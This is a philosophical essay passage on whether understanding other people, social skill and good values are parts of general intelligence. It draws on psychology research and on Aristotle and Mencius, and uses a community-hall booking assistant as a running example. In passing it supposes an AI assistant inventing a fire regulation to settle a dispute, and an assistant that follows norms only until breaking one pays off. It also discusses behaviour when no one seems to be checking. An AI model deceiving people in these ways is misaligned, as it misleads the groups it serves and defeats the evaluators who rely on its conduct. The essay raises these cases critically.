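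Suppose a researcher asks a representative sample of 100 adults in the town whether a games night in the week of the funerals is acceptable. Seventy say no and thirty, many of them connected with the youth club, say yes. If the researcher treats the majority's answer as correct, the thirty are marked wrong. If the test has twenty such questions and the same thirty people dissent every time, they get the lowest scores for social cognition, although they may understand perfectly well what their neighbours think. A system that copies the majority will score the same as the other seventy and higher than the thirty.

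Psychologists met this problem when they built tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. Their best-known ability test, the MSCEIT, can score an answer by the share of people in a large sample who chose it. Under that rule, "no" would earn 0.7 in the town and "yes" 0.3. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, who developed the test, also tried an answer key from specialists. Their paper *Measuring Emotional Intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (2003) reported that 21 emotion researchers picked many of the same answers as 2,112 members of the general sample. The specialists agreed with one another especially well where research gives clearer answers, as with emotions in faces. That is reassuring for questions about faces, but nobody has comparable expertise in the right answer about a games night.

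The researcher could instead ask what a particular group would say. The question "Would most of the youth club mind?" has a factual answer, which she can check by asking its members. The table compares two assistants under each rule. The conformist always gives the town's majority view, while the predictor works out what the group in question thinks. In the last row, each assistant has to predict the majority view in the youth club (yes) and in the prayer group (no), for half a mark each.

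| Scoring rule | Conformist | Predictor | Youth club member giving her own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer is correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marks equal the share who agree | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Predict each group's answer | 0.5 | 1 | Not applicable |

Only the last rule distinguishes the assistant that understands the town from the one that repeats its most common opinion. Applying it doesn't require deciding who is right about the games night, so a test of the understanding claim can mostly avoid the problem.

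Burnell and colleagues want a human baseline drawn from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That prevents a laboratory from comparing its system only with its own engineers. But a minority can be represented in exact proportion and still be outvoted on every question. The sample also excludes teenagers, who have the most at stake in the games night, and any older member of the prayer group who left school early. Sampling more widely would not by itself be enough, because a representative sample of the world's adults would contain more Indians and Chinese than people of any other nationality, and their shared answer might be wrong for this town.

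The damage may be limited, because societies rank many everyday behaviours in a similar order. All three rules give nearly the same result where nearly everyone agrees. But they diverge over contested norms, and the dispute about pluralism concerns skill in handling those norms.

Researchers can test the skill claim by looking at outcomes, such as whether all three groups accept an arrangement for the games night and keep to it. They then don't have to decide beforehand which arrangement is correct, but an invented fire regulation earns as many marks as an honest compromise. A researcher who deducts marks for the lie is measuring conduct as well as skill.

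### A century of trying to measure social intelligence

People have long asked whether social ability is a distinct part of human intelligence. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished social intelligence from the kinds people use with ideas and with mechanical things. Liu and colleagues quote his definition of it as the ability to understand and manage people and to "act wisely in human relations." They point out that this covers both understanding and effective action, and that later psychologists often kept only one. Wedeck, for example, defined social intelligence as the capacity to judge other people's feelings, moods and motives correctly. Thorndike's word "wisely" leaves it unclear whether social intelligence requires good values, since a swindler who picks his victims well acts shrewdly but few people would call him wise.

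Early researchers had difficulty measuring social intelligence. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test of the 1920s asked people to judge social situations, remember names and faces, and identify the state of mind behind a remark. Most of this involved reading and choosing words. Thorndike's son Robert and Saul Stein reviewed the evidence in *An Evaluation of the Attempts to Measure Social Intelligence* (1937) and concluded that the test largely measured verbal ability. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, thought social intelligence was just general intelligence applied to social situations. By 1960 the psychologist Lee Cronbach considered the concept still undefined and unmeasured after decades of work.

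Ford and Tisak had more success in *A Further Search for Social Intelligence* (1983) by looking at how effectively people behaved. They collected ratings of social competence for more than 600 high school students from the students themselves, their classmates and their teachers, added a judgement based on an interview, and compared these with grades and academic test scores. The social measures formed a group separate from the academic ones. This suggests written tests had missed something real. It could also mean that raters gave high marks to students they liked, in which case the measure included kindness along with skill.

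Many tests of language models' social understanding consist of written questions. Because the models are extremely good with words, a high score may reflect verbal ability, as Robert Thorndike and Stein found in people.

### Emotional intelligence beneath general intelligence

MacCann, Joseph and colleagues provided some of the best evidence for counting a social ability as part of human intelligence, in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014). They tested 688 students at colleges and community colleges in the United States. Fifteen tests measured five established abilities, three for each: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval from memory. Six more measured how well students perceived, understood and managed emotions.

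They then compared several statistical models of how the scores might fit together. In the hierarchical model, test scores depend on broad abilities such as visual processing, and the broad abilities depend in turn on a general factor that psychologists call *g*. Emotional intelligence enters as another broad ability. If every variable has a variance of 1, the model says

E = 0.80 · g + e,

where E is emotional intelligence and e is whatever is specific to it. The loading of 0.80 is the correlation between emotional intelligence and *g*. Its square, 0.64, is the share of the variation in emotional intelligence that goes with *g*, which leaves 0.36 for the specific part. MacCann and colleagues concluded that emotional intelligence is an ability of similar standing to visual processing, and they suggested adding it to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which Hendrycks and colleagues based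 their AGI score.

The hierarchical model fitted the data adequately, but so did a model in which the three emotional abilities were separate factors that correlated with the five others. The results are therefore consistent with a single emotional intelligence beneath *g* but do not prove that it exists. The students were also a narrower group than the general population. In the tests of emotional management, people judge which actions would be effective, so a high score does not show that someone calms angry people in practice, let alone that they want to.

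Theory of mind is less closely related to general intelligence. In *Eyes and IQ* (2014), Baker, Peterson and colleagues combined 77 results from 3,583 people. All had taken a test in which they looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what the person was thinking or feeling. Performance correlated with intelligence at 0.24, and the correlation did not differ between verbal and non-verbal intelligence.

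A correlation r can be turned into something easier to picture. If two abilities follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the share of people above the median on one who are also above the median on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The share is 50% for r = 0, about 58% for r = 0.24, and about 80% for r = 0.80. The correlations of 0.24 and 0.80 are not strictly comparable, because the second is between factors after the model has removed measurement error, while errors in single tests lower correlations. The eyes test is also a narrow measure, and its answer key again depends partly on agreement, because its designers kept only photographs for which at least half of a trial group chose the intended word. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that anyone intelligent enough will read other people well.

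### Understanding without caring

The middle view also requires that understanding can be separated from good values. Human evidence bears on this more directly than thought experiments about sand. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits including callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and impulsive or antisocial behaviour. If intelligence made people care about others, psychopathic traits should be much rarer among intelligent people.

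Psychopathic traits are hardly any rarer among more intelligent people. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and either psychopathy or the related traits of narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate). *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. By the formula above, about 48% of people with above-median intelligence would have above-median psychopathy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

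That small average combines parts of psychopathy that relate to intelligence in opposite directions. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the interpersonal part, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, went with slightly higher intelligence, while the emotional part, which includes callousness, went with slightly lower intelligence. So intelligent people may be a little less callous on average, but the link is far too weak to judge how callous a particular person is from their intelligence.

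An intelligent person can still understand others poorly, so someone could reply that callous people simply do not grasp what others feel. *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less empathy for victims of aggression than a comparison group did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in working out what other people think. Autistic boys had difficulty with tasks about other people's thoughts, but reported concern for victims similar to the comparison group's. The groups were small and the boys described their own feelings, so the study can't establish that understanding was fully intact in the boys with psychopathic tendencies. But both patterns are hard to explain if understanding and caring are one ability.

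In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied three-year-olds who had been unable to deceive an opponent in a game. They taught some of the children about beliefs and other mental states, and others about physical concepts. The children who learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Understanding other minds better gave them a new way to mislead people, but it did not make them bad children, since bluffing in a game is harmless.

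On average, children with a better theory of mind are also somewhat kinder. *Theory of Mind and Prosocial Behavior in Childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children in total and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and behaviour such as helping and comforting. We would expect this if most children already care about others and understanding shows them how to help. We should not assume the same of a system when it is unclear whether it cares about people.

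In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011), Côté, DeCelles and colleagues tested something close to that explanation in adults. They measured how much people knew about regulating emotions. Among those who knew more, caring a great deal about being moral was more strongly linked to cooperating in a game that rewarded selfishness, and being Machiavellian was more strongly linked to mistreating colleagues. Knowledge about emotions seems to have helped people act on the values they already had.

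These findings support the middle view in humans. They also make it hard to maintain that great understanding cannot be combined with indifference. But we cannot infer from them how often AI systems will combine the two, since nobody raised those systems in families or gave them human emotions.

### What differences between people can show

Factor analysis describes how people differ, which limits what it can establish about intelligence itself. If every student in a sample could tell that a sobbing man is unhappy, scores on a test of that ability would not vary, so the test would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis. Yet a person or machine without the ability would be at a severe disadvantage. The abilities that matter most for living among people could be missing from statistical models because nearly everyone has them.

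A common factor also doesn't have to reflect a common cause. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues showed this with a mathematical model in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). In the model, each ability starts out independent but helps the others grow, as a larger vocabulary helps a child follow an argument. The abilities end up correlated, and a factor analyst would find *g*, even though nothing in the model corresponds to it. A loading of 0.80 on *g* might therefore arise because emotional and other abilities support each other during childhood. An AI system that does not develop this way could have one kind of ability without the other.

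This objection weakens the case for applying MacCann and colleagues' results to machines. It weakens the taxonomy much less, because Burnell and colleagues also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, and because their main argument is that most people can do tasks that a system with poor social cognition could not. One can check this claim without a theory of why abilities correlate in humans. The same objection makes the absence of social ability from older lists equally inconclusive.

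### Can skill with norms be separated from willingness to follow them?

Burnell and colleagues define social skills as the ability to recognise, understand and act according to norms. But acting according to norms seems to be what someone disposed to follow them does. If the ability cannot be distinguished from the disposition, the taxonomy includes alignment after all.

The council could try to separate the ability from the tendency by telling the assistant to treat every group as a considerate neighbour would. If it does well when told to and badly otherwise, it has the ability but lacks the tendency. zxsimon raises a problem with tests of executive functions that also applies here. A score depends partly on how well the prompt draws out the ability, and the model may not be making its best effort. An assistant that failed to act considerately after being told to might have the ability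 but have misunderstood the instruction or been unwilling to follow it.

A harder problem is that norms often apply without anyone mentioning them. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that asks a question during a family argument. The robot might have kept quiet if someone had told it to wait for a good moment, but a person with social skill doesn't need to be told. Social ability includes noticing when a norm applies, and what an agent notices depends partly on what it cares about.

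Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers found a possible human case in *Psychopaths Fail to Automatically Take the Perspective of Others* (2018). Prisoners looked at a picture of a room and said how many dots they could see, or how many a figure in the room could see. When people count their own dots, they usually slow down if the figure sees a different number, apparently because they take its point of view automatically. Prisoners high in psychopathy showed less of this interference, but they did take the figure's perspective when the task required it. Some psychologists think such figures only direct people's attention, which would make the slowing a poor measure of perspective-taking. If it is a good measure, these men could consider another person's perspective but often did not. It is hard to say whether this was because they lacked a skill or because they lacked concern for others.

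Brain injury can also impair people's conduct while leaving their knowledge of norms intact, without any obvious loss of goodwill. In 1991 Saver and Damasio described a man known as EVR, who had damage to the lower front part of his brain after surgery for a tumour. His intelligence remained high, and he did at least as well as other people on tests about social situations, the consequences of actions and moral dilemmas. Yet his decisions in daily life became disastrous, and he lost his job, savings and marriage. A written test of social cognition would have missed his problem. He harmed himself at least as much as others, so bad values alone don't seem to explain his behaviour.

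Recognising something doesn't always lead to acting on it, even in tasks that involve no norms. In one of zxsimon's games, the conditions changed halfway through, and a small language model, Claude Haiku, wrote that putting everything into building a farm had been a critical mistake but then carried on building. An assistant might similarly recognise that the mourning has changed what is acceptable and still confirm the games night, through a failure of control rather than callousness.

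Skill and disposition are therefore harder to separate than a list of faculties suggests. Someone who never notices other people's needs unless prompted is lacking in both, and a test that records only behaviour will measure the two together. But the alignment claim does not follow, because following norms well is poor evidence of motive. In a survey of 200 adults in the United States, Mathur and colleagues found that people judged the social intelligence of AI agents mainly by their visible behaviour. A patient swindler would do well by that standard for years, because he follows every norm until he can gain by breaking one.

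Norms can also be unfair. If the town's custom is that the older groups choose their evenings first, an assistant with excellent social skills will recognise the custom, follow it and persuade everyone to accept a timetable that still denies the youth club its Fridays.

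## The view that living with others' values is part of being intelligent

Some thinkers hold that living with people whose values differ from one's own is part of general intelligence, and a few of them include caring about those people. They would call an assistant's intelligence incomplete if it persuaded a whole town to accept an unfair timetable, even though it would score well for social cognition in Google DeepMind's taxonomy. Their arguments start from human evolution, from how communities hold together, or from an ancient idea of practical wisdom. Only the argument from wisdom leads directly to the alignment claim.

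### Did living together make humans intelligent?

Large brains use a lot of energy, so biologists want to know what primates gain from them. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed the social brain hypothesis, which holds that large brains help primates manage life in large groups. An animal in such a group has to keep track of who is allied with whom, who shares and who takes revenge. Dunbar found that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Later evidence is less favourable. *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicts brain size better than social life does. Fruit eaters have larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find.

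According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, young human children have a special talent for learning from other people, which they use to learn the words, tools and number systems that later make them better than apes at nearly everything. If this is right, small children should be far ahead of apes at social tasks while still about equal at physical ones.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tasks to 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantity and cause. For example, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward while someone moved the cups. In the social tasks, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, follow a pointing finger or work out what someone was trying to do. Children and chimpanzees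 both got about 68% right on the physical tasks, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74%, while both ape species got 33% to 36%.

Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair. The children dealt with their own species and had a parent close by, while the apes had to read humans. Unease around people can't explain the whole gap, because people also gave the apes the physical tasks. But only the social tasks depended on understanding a human. Russell, Lyn and colleagues (2011) later tested apes that had grown up with a lot of human communication. These apes did better than apes from ordinary captivity, especially at communicating, and scored close to the children. Upbringing therefore probably accounts for part of the difference that Herrmann and colleagues found.

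This correction weakens the idea that humans are born with a unique talent, but if anything it supports the idea that social life builds intelligence. Neither idea implies that social ability is part of intelligence. A man who learned to swim from his sister can still swim when she is away. Similarly, every intelligent adult might have become intelligent through other people without the intelligence itself being social.

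### Intelligence as a property of groups

One reply is that individuals never fully possess this intelligence, because much of it belongs to their group. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Joel Leibo and colleagues give the example of a group that might avoid poisonous plants because its members think the plants are sacred to the gods and punish anyone who eats them. The practice protects the group from poisoning even if no member knows the plants are poisonous.

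Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that the unit of human intelligence is the "collective brain". Henrich describes small, isolated populations that lost their ancestors' technologies because the social networks that passed on complex skills broke down. In Bakshi's own example, from law, a system trained on centuries of court judgments has the products of a tradition, while a judge also takes part in that tradition by giving reasons that later judges cite, distinguish or extend.

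It is less clear that a general intelligence has to take part. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information, and a system might do that using only the products. Bakshi admits that the need to participate is harder to establish than the need for the products, and makes the more moderate claim that the intelligence characteristic of human civilisation is spread across the processes that transmit it. One could accept this and still think a single machine could be generally intelligent.

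Two of Bakshi's 23 requirements for general intelligence come close to social navigation. They are social intelligence and structured disagreement, which is the capacity to deal with organised challenge and to reason strategically against an opponent. Every requirement is supposed to meet four conditions: any general intelligence would need it, it does not follow from another requirement, it belongs to a distinct level of description, and at least two independent fields support it. But Bakshi examines only six requirements in depth and describes the other 17, including these two, as candidates that need fuller investigation, so the case for including them is thin. The main reason given for social intelligence is that human cognition evolved where survival depended on modelling other minds, which is again a point about origins.

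Bakshi also calls the requirements non-reducible, a term from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Money, for example, can be coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's computer, so no physical description picks out exactly the things that are money. Bakshi infers that progress at one level, such as computing, is not in itself progress at another, such as institutions. That may be true, but better training could still produce social ability even if nobody can define social ability in terms of training, just as a mint makes money by stamping metal. Non-reducibility also doesn't show that a general intelligence needs social ability.

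In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues more broadly that intelligence is social at every scale, starting with cooperating cells. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he, the sociologist James Evans and the philosopher Benjamin Bratton describe intelligence as plural and relational, and expect it to grow through societies of people and AI agents rather than through one enormous mind. Some evidence for their view comes from single systems. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues found that language models trained to reason at length often write as if several people with different outlooks were questioning and correcting one another. Such exchanges became more common when the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers.

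This suggests that disagreement helps reasoning, but the participants in these exchanges are all parts of one system working on one problem. They have no separate needs of their own, such as preparing for a concert or mourning a friend, so a system could become very good at arguing with itself and still be poor at sharing a hall with people who need it for different things.

Studies of human groups bear more directly on social skill. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This general group ability correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence but at 0.26 with their average score on a test of reading people's mental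 states from their eyes. However, Bates and Gupta (2017) found in three studies of 312 people that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, so it is uncertain how much social sensitivity adds to a group's performance.

Even a large effect would only show that social skill makes groups more effective at their tasks. In a footnote to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) remark that people become more intelligent by interacting with the world and with other people, and that societies of AI agents can too. This is plausible, but it makes interaction a cause of intelligence rather than a part of it. Such interaction also has little to do with benefiting outsiders, since the members of a price-fixing cartel need to listen to one another too.

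### Belonging to a community

Leibo and colleagues give a more detailed account of living with others. They contrast two ideas of what a person is. One is that a person is a being that reasons and uses words, a standard they think AI systems now meet. The other is that a person is someone who takes part in a political community. Whether an AI system takes part depends partly on whether people accept it and find its behaviour appropriate, so Leibo and colleagues set out to explain what makes behaviour appropriate.

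They begin by modelling a person's decisions as pattern completion, which is how a language model continues a text. A person in effect answers three questions, which they take from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers a rule against eating apples, she will also eat the banana, and the rule will affect many later choices. She doesn't need to calculate a reward in any of these cases.

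Some of these patterns are conventions, which people reproduce because of precedent. English speakers say "hello" when they answer the phone, although another word would do. To define this exactly, Leibo and colleagues imagine editing someone's memories. Let p(a | o, m) be the probability that a person with memories m does a after observing o. Now replace a with a different action b in all the relevant memories, and call the result m′. In a slightly simplified form, the person is sensitive to convention if

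p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m) and p(a | o, m′) < p(b | o, m′).

The first condition means that editing the memories makes the old action less likely, and the second means that the new action becomes more likely than the old one. In their example, if all of a person's memories of "hello" became memories of "duck duck duck", that person would start greeting people with "duck duck duck". If a carpenter uses a technique because the joints hold, it is not a convention in this sense.

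When a convention needs everyone to take part and people act independently, the chance that it holds is the product of each person's chance of complying. Suppose 100 people observe a minute's silence, and each independently keeps quiet with probability 0.99. The chance that nobody breaks the silence is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a probability of 0.999 each, it rises to about 90%. Large groups can therefore sustain such conventions only if nearly every member is very reliable. Precedent also cannot stop people from doing something they strongly prefer.

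A sanction is anything people say or do to convey approval or disapproval. A person is sensitive to a negative sanction if remembering it makes them less likely to do what provoked it, even if someone else did it first. For example, a teenager who hears neighbours criticise a party held during a period of mourning can learn from this without having been there. When disapproval becomes a convention across a society, so that even strangers disapprove of the same things, it supports what Leibo and colleagues call a norm.

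They expect that newcomers who can recognise disapproval will adopt existing norms. But disapproval can be hard to recognise. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly.

Leibo and colleagues use the theory to explain five features of appropriateness. The examples here come from the hall.

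| Feature | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependence | Situation, role and culture are part of the pattern that a person continues | A games night is welcome one Friday and offensive the next |
| Arbitrariness | Precedent and sanctions can support almost any behaviour | Mourners wear black, although another colour would do |
| Automaticity | People have absorbed familiar norms so thoroughly that they seldom deliberate | Visitors lower their voices without thinking |
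| Dynamism | Each person who changes gives others a reason to change | Once some families welcome music again, others soon follow |
| Sanctioning | Norms depend on people's approval and disapproval | Neighbours complain about a party |

Norms can change abruptly. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which whole groups adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group. An assistant that learned a town's norms last year may therefore be wrong about them now.

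Much social behavior is automatic, which complicates the claim about understanding. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can usually behave appropriately without elaborate reasoning about other minds, because a norm applies to everyone and they need not think about anyone in particular. Reasoning matters more in unfamiliar cases, which Leibo and colleagues illustrate with a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha is stranded in Dallas overnight and phones an old friend there without a second thought. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, she would have hesitated to call a friend there, because she would not know whether he would find the call welcome, rude or a burden. Social navigation most clearly demands intelligence in cases like the one in Tokyo, where habit is not enough.

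### Why appropriateness instead of alignment?

Leibo and colleagues think appropriateness is a more useful goal for AI than alignment, partly because they consider earlier worries outdated. Researchers once thought it would be hard to make a cleaning robot throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but a language model can already identify which of the two is likely to belong to someone.

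More fundamentally, Leibo and colleagues object that alignment research tends to seek either obedience to a user or a goal that everyone secretly shares. They discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. They argue that this idea treats all moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding. In their view, some disagreements will survive any argument, and looking for the single correct goal could lead one group to impose its values on the others. They prefer compromise, toleration and many AI systems that different communities can adapt.

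Leibo and colleagues say that specialised systems are important "for achieving AI appropriateness, not AI capability," so their argument is not about intelligence. They imagine a single language model behind two phone apps, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. The model has the same abilities in both, but a rude joke is appropriate only in the comedy app. They also leave open the possibility of a single AGI.

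Their theory supports the constituent claim only with an extra premise, that general intelligence consists partly in being a competent member of a community. The premise has some appeal, because people often judge one another's intelligence by how they cope with life, and most of life involves others. But membership depends on acceptance, so if the council voted to ignore everything the assistant said, the assistant would lose its place in the community without becoming less intelligent.

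A defender could reply that intelligence requires only the ability to take part in a community, whether or not anyone accepts the system. This is more plausible, but it supports only the understanding and skill claims. It does not support the alignment claim, since an agent can use that ability to exploit the other members.

Even a sincere wish to behave appropriately would not be enough, because what a community finds appropriate can be wrong. Leibo and colleagues point out that many people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that colleagues ask women more often than men to take on unrewarding tasks, and that women accept more often. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus, she behaved inappropriately by the standards of many people around her. The theory can explain how such an act might weaken a norm, but the theory alone can't explain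 why the norm deserved to be weakened.

### The solitary mathematician

A mathematician could live alone, answer no letters and prove several important theorems. She would seem extremely intelligent, even though nothing she did involved living with other people's values.

Her intelligence would be broad as well as deep if she also repaired her own roof, grew her food, taught herself languages and knew history well, all while remaining alone. This answers the reply one could make that she is brilliant at only one thing and so lacks *general* intelligence. The reply would also imply that people who find ordinary social life difficult lack general intelligence. Many autistic people find it hard to read people who are not autistic, and people who are not autistic often find it hard to read them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that either group lacks general intelligence.

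Another reply is that the mathematician isn't really solitary. She learned her notation and methods from others, and her idea of a good proof comes from a community. Leibo and colleagues say that every community has epistemic norms, which determine the kinds of argument its members accept. Some readers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein go further and argue that nobody can follow a rule correctly without a community whose practice sets the standard. If they are right, even private mathematics is social in a sense. But it requires very little of what managing the hall requires. Mathematicians mostly agree about what counts as a proof, and someone could master their standards without knowing how to handle three groups who want the hall on the same Friday.

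Suppose lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of her. The copy could write out the same proofs without ever having met anyone. Donald Davidson, who invented a similar case about himself, thought that such a copy would not mean anything by its words, because meaning depends on past contact with the world. If he is right, her contact with roofs and vegetables matters as well as her contact with people. And anyone who defines AGI by performance would give her and the copy the same score.

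A better reply concedes that the mathematician is intelligent and makes a claim only about AGI. A person can be intelligent without being able to do everything that people do. But by most definitions an AGI must be able to do nearly all of it, including teaching, nursing, managing and selling, which all involve people whose values differ. This is a good argument for including understanding and skill in the standard for AGI, but it leaves the defender with the middle view, which doesn't require good values.

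### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to find and carry out whatever leads to one's goal. Cleverness is admirable when the goal is noble, but it is mere unscrupulousness when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live, therefore requires good goals as well as cleverness. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The assistant that invented the fire regulation was clever in his sense, but not practically wise.

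This is more than a choice of words only if bad character affects a person's thinking. Aristotle claims that it does, because vice distorts people's view of what is worth aiming at. John McDowell gave the idea a modern form in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which compares virtue to perception. On this account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires. Suppose the youth club's leader phones the assistant and sounds angry. An agent that cares about the teenagers may realise that one of them has lost a friend and dreads spending Friday alone, while an agent that only wants to keep the hall full may hear just another complaint. The second agent would then miss the most important fact in the conversation because it doesn't care about the teenagers.

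A good swindler, though, would notice the teenager's grief and use it. A defender of McDowell can answthat the swindler fails to see the grief as a reason to help, and that this too is a failure to understand the situation. Someone who follows Hume would say that the swindler understands the situation fully and lacks only the desire to help. Both descriptions fit his behaviour equally well, so no test of what he knows about the teenager will settle which is right.

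The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, connected wisdom with feeling. He claimed that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not out of a wish to please the parents or win praise. He called this compassion the sprout of benevolence. He thought the sense of right and wrong was equally natural, and called it the sprout of wisdom. He believed people had to cultivate both.

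Mencius also discussed a case in which context changes what is right. Custom forbade men and women to touch hands when passing things to each other, and someone asked him whether a man should use his hand to rescue his drowning sister-in-law. Mencius answered that only a beast would let her drown. A man who kept to the custom would know the norm but lack the judgement to see when something else matters more. The assistant needs similar judgement during the mourning.

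Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, applies this tradition to AI. As City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* reports, he points out that AlphaGo mastered the board game Go but never decided that Go was worth playing. He argues that human intelligence can't be understood entirely as success at goals that others have set. He suggests replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with something like a "Mencian test" of whether an AI recognises suffering and responds with compassion. He also asks whether even a perfect response would demonstrate moral intelligence or only convincingly simulate it.

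That question is a serious difficulty for the proposal if the test is a conversation. A system trained on condolence letters can write a good one whatever its goals are. Mencius's example suggests a partial remedy, because he rules out reward and reputation as motives. Examiners could likewise observe how an assistant treats the youth club when kindness lowers the rent and it sees no sign that anyone is checking. Consistent help in many such cases would be evidence of a compassionate disposition, at least in its behaviour. It would not show that the assistant feels anything, but the alignment claim does not require feeling.

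This is the only argument for the constituent view that reaches the alignment claim. A practically wise agent would act well, and because Aristotle thought of virtue as a firm and lasting state of character, it would keep acting well when circumstances changed. But good ends are not necessarily shared by everyone affected. Aristotle defended slavery, so his idea of good character did not guarantee benefit to all. A wise assistant would also need a way to act when the choir, the prayer group and the youth club have different and perhaps incommensurable ideas of what is good.

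The argument also depends on treating practical wisdom as part of general intelligence, and Aristotle gives only limited support for that. He counts practical wisdom as one of several excellences of the intellect. He observes that young people can become excellent at mathematics without being practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience of particular situations. He adds that people called Thales and Anaxagoras wise because they knew remarkable and difficult things, but did not think them practically wise. On his account, a solitary mathematician has an intellectual excellence but may still lack practical wisdom.

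A defender can reply that a mind without practical wisdom cannot be fully general, since every human being has to decide what is worth doing. Critics of the orthogonality thesis made a similar point about the ability to question one's goals. But a system could lack practical wisdom and still outperform people at science, engineering and persuasion. Refusing to call that system an AGI would express a judgement about what matters in a mind without changing what the system can do.

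## The view that defining intelligence is already a choice of values

Two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI, because one thinks practical wisdom matters in a mind and the other does not. Some philosophers and AI researchers think every dispute over the boundary of intelligence is partly a disagreement about values like this one. On their view, no fact settles whether social navigation is part of general intelligence, because where people draw the boundary depends on their purpose.

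### Words that describe and praise

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates something. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, give the example of "open-minded", which describes how someone responds to new evidence and also praises them. "Health" is thick too. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and nobody can apply that definition without some idea of what it means for a life to go well.

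They argue that intelligence is a thick concept because calling people intelligent credits them with abilities worth having. Someone has to decide which abilities are worth having. A hall assistant might remember every booking since 1950, notice that the choir's leader has agreed reluctantly, or recite the booking rules backwards. All three are real abilities, but most people would hesitate to count the last as intelligence, and measuring it more precisely would not help them decide.

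Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by replacing "intelligence" with a technical term. Warne and Burningham, for example, propose studying only the general factor *g*, because statistical analysis determines its boundaries. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general differences between people. Researchers still disagree about how many narrower domains there are, and have long worried that *g* itself varies with the set of tests. Whoever chooses the tests may therefore still influence the result.

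That choice usually serves a purpose. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and a school with that aim cares more about whether a child can follow a lesson than whether she can settle a quarrel. Values also matter when researchers check whether a test works. The psychologist Arthur Jensen considered an IQ test valid if it predicted how well people do in some larger and more important activity. A test might predict exam results well but friendships badly, so somebody has to judge which activities are important.

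### Choices within definitions of AGI

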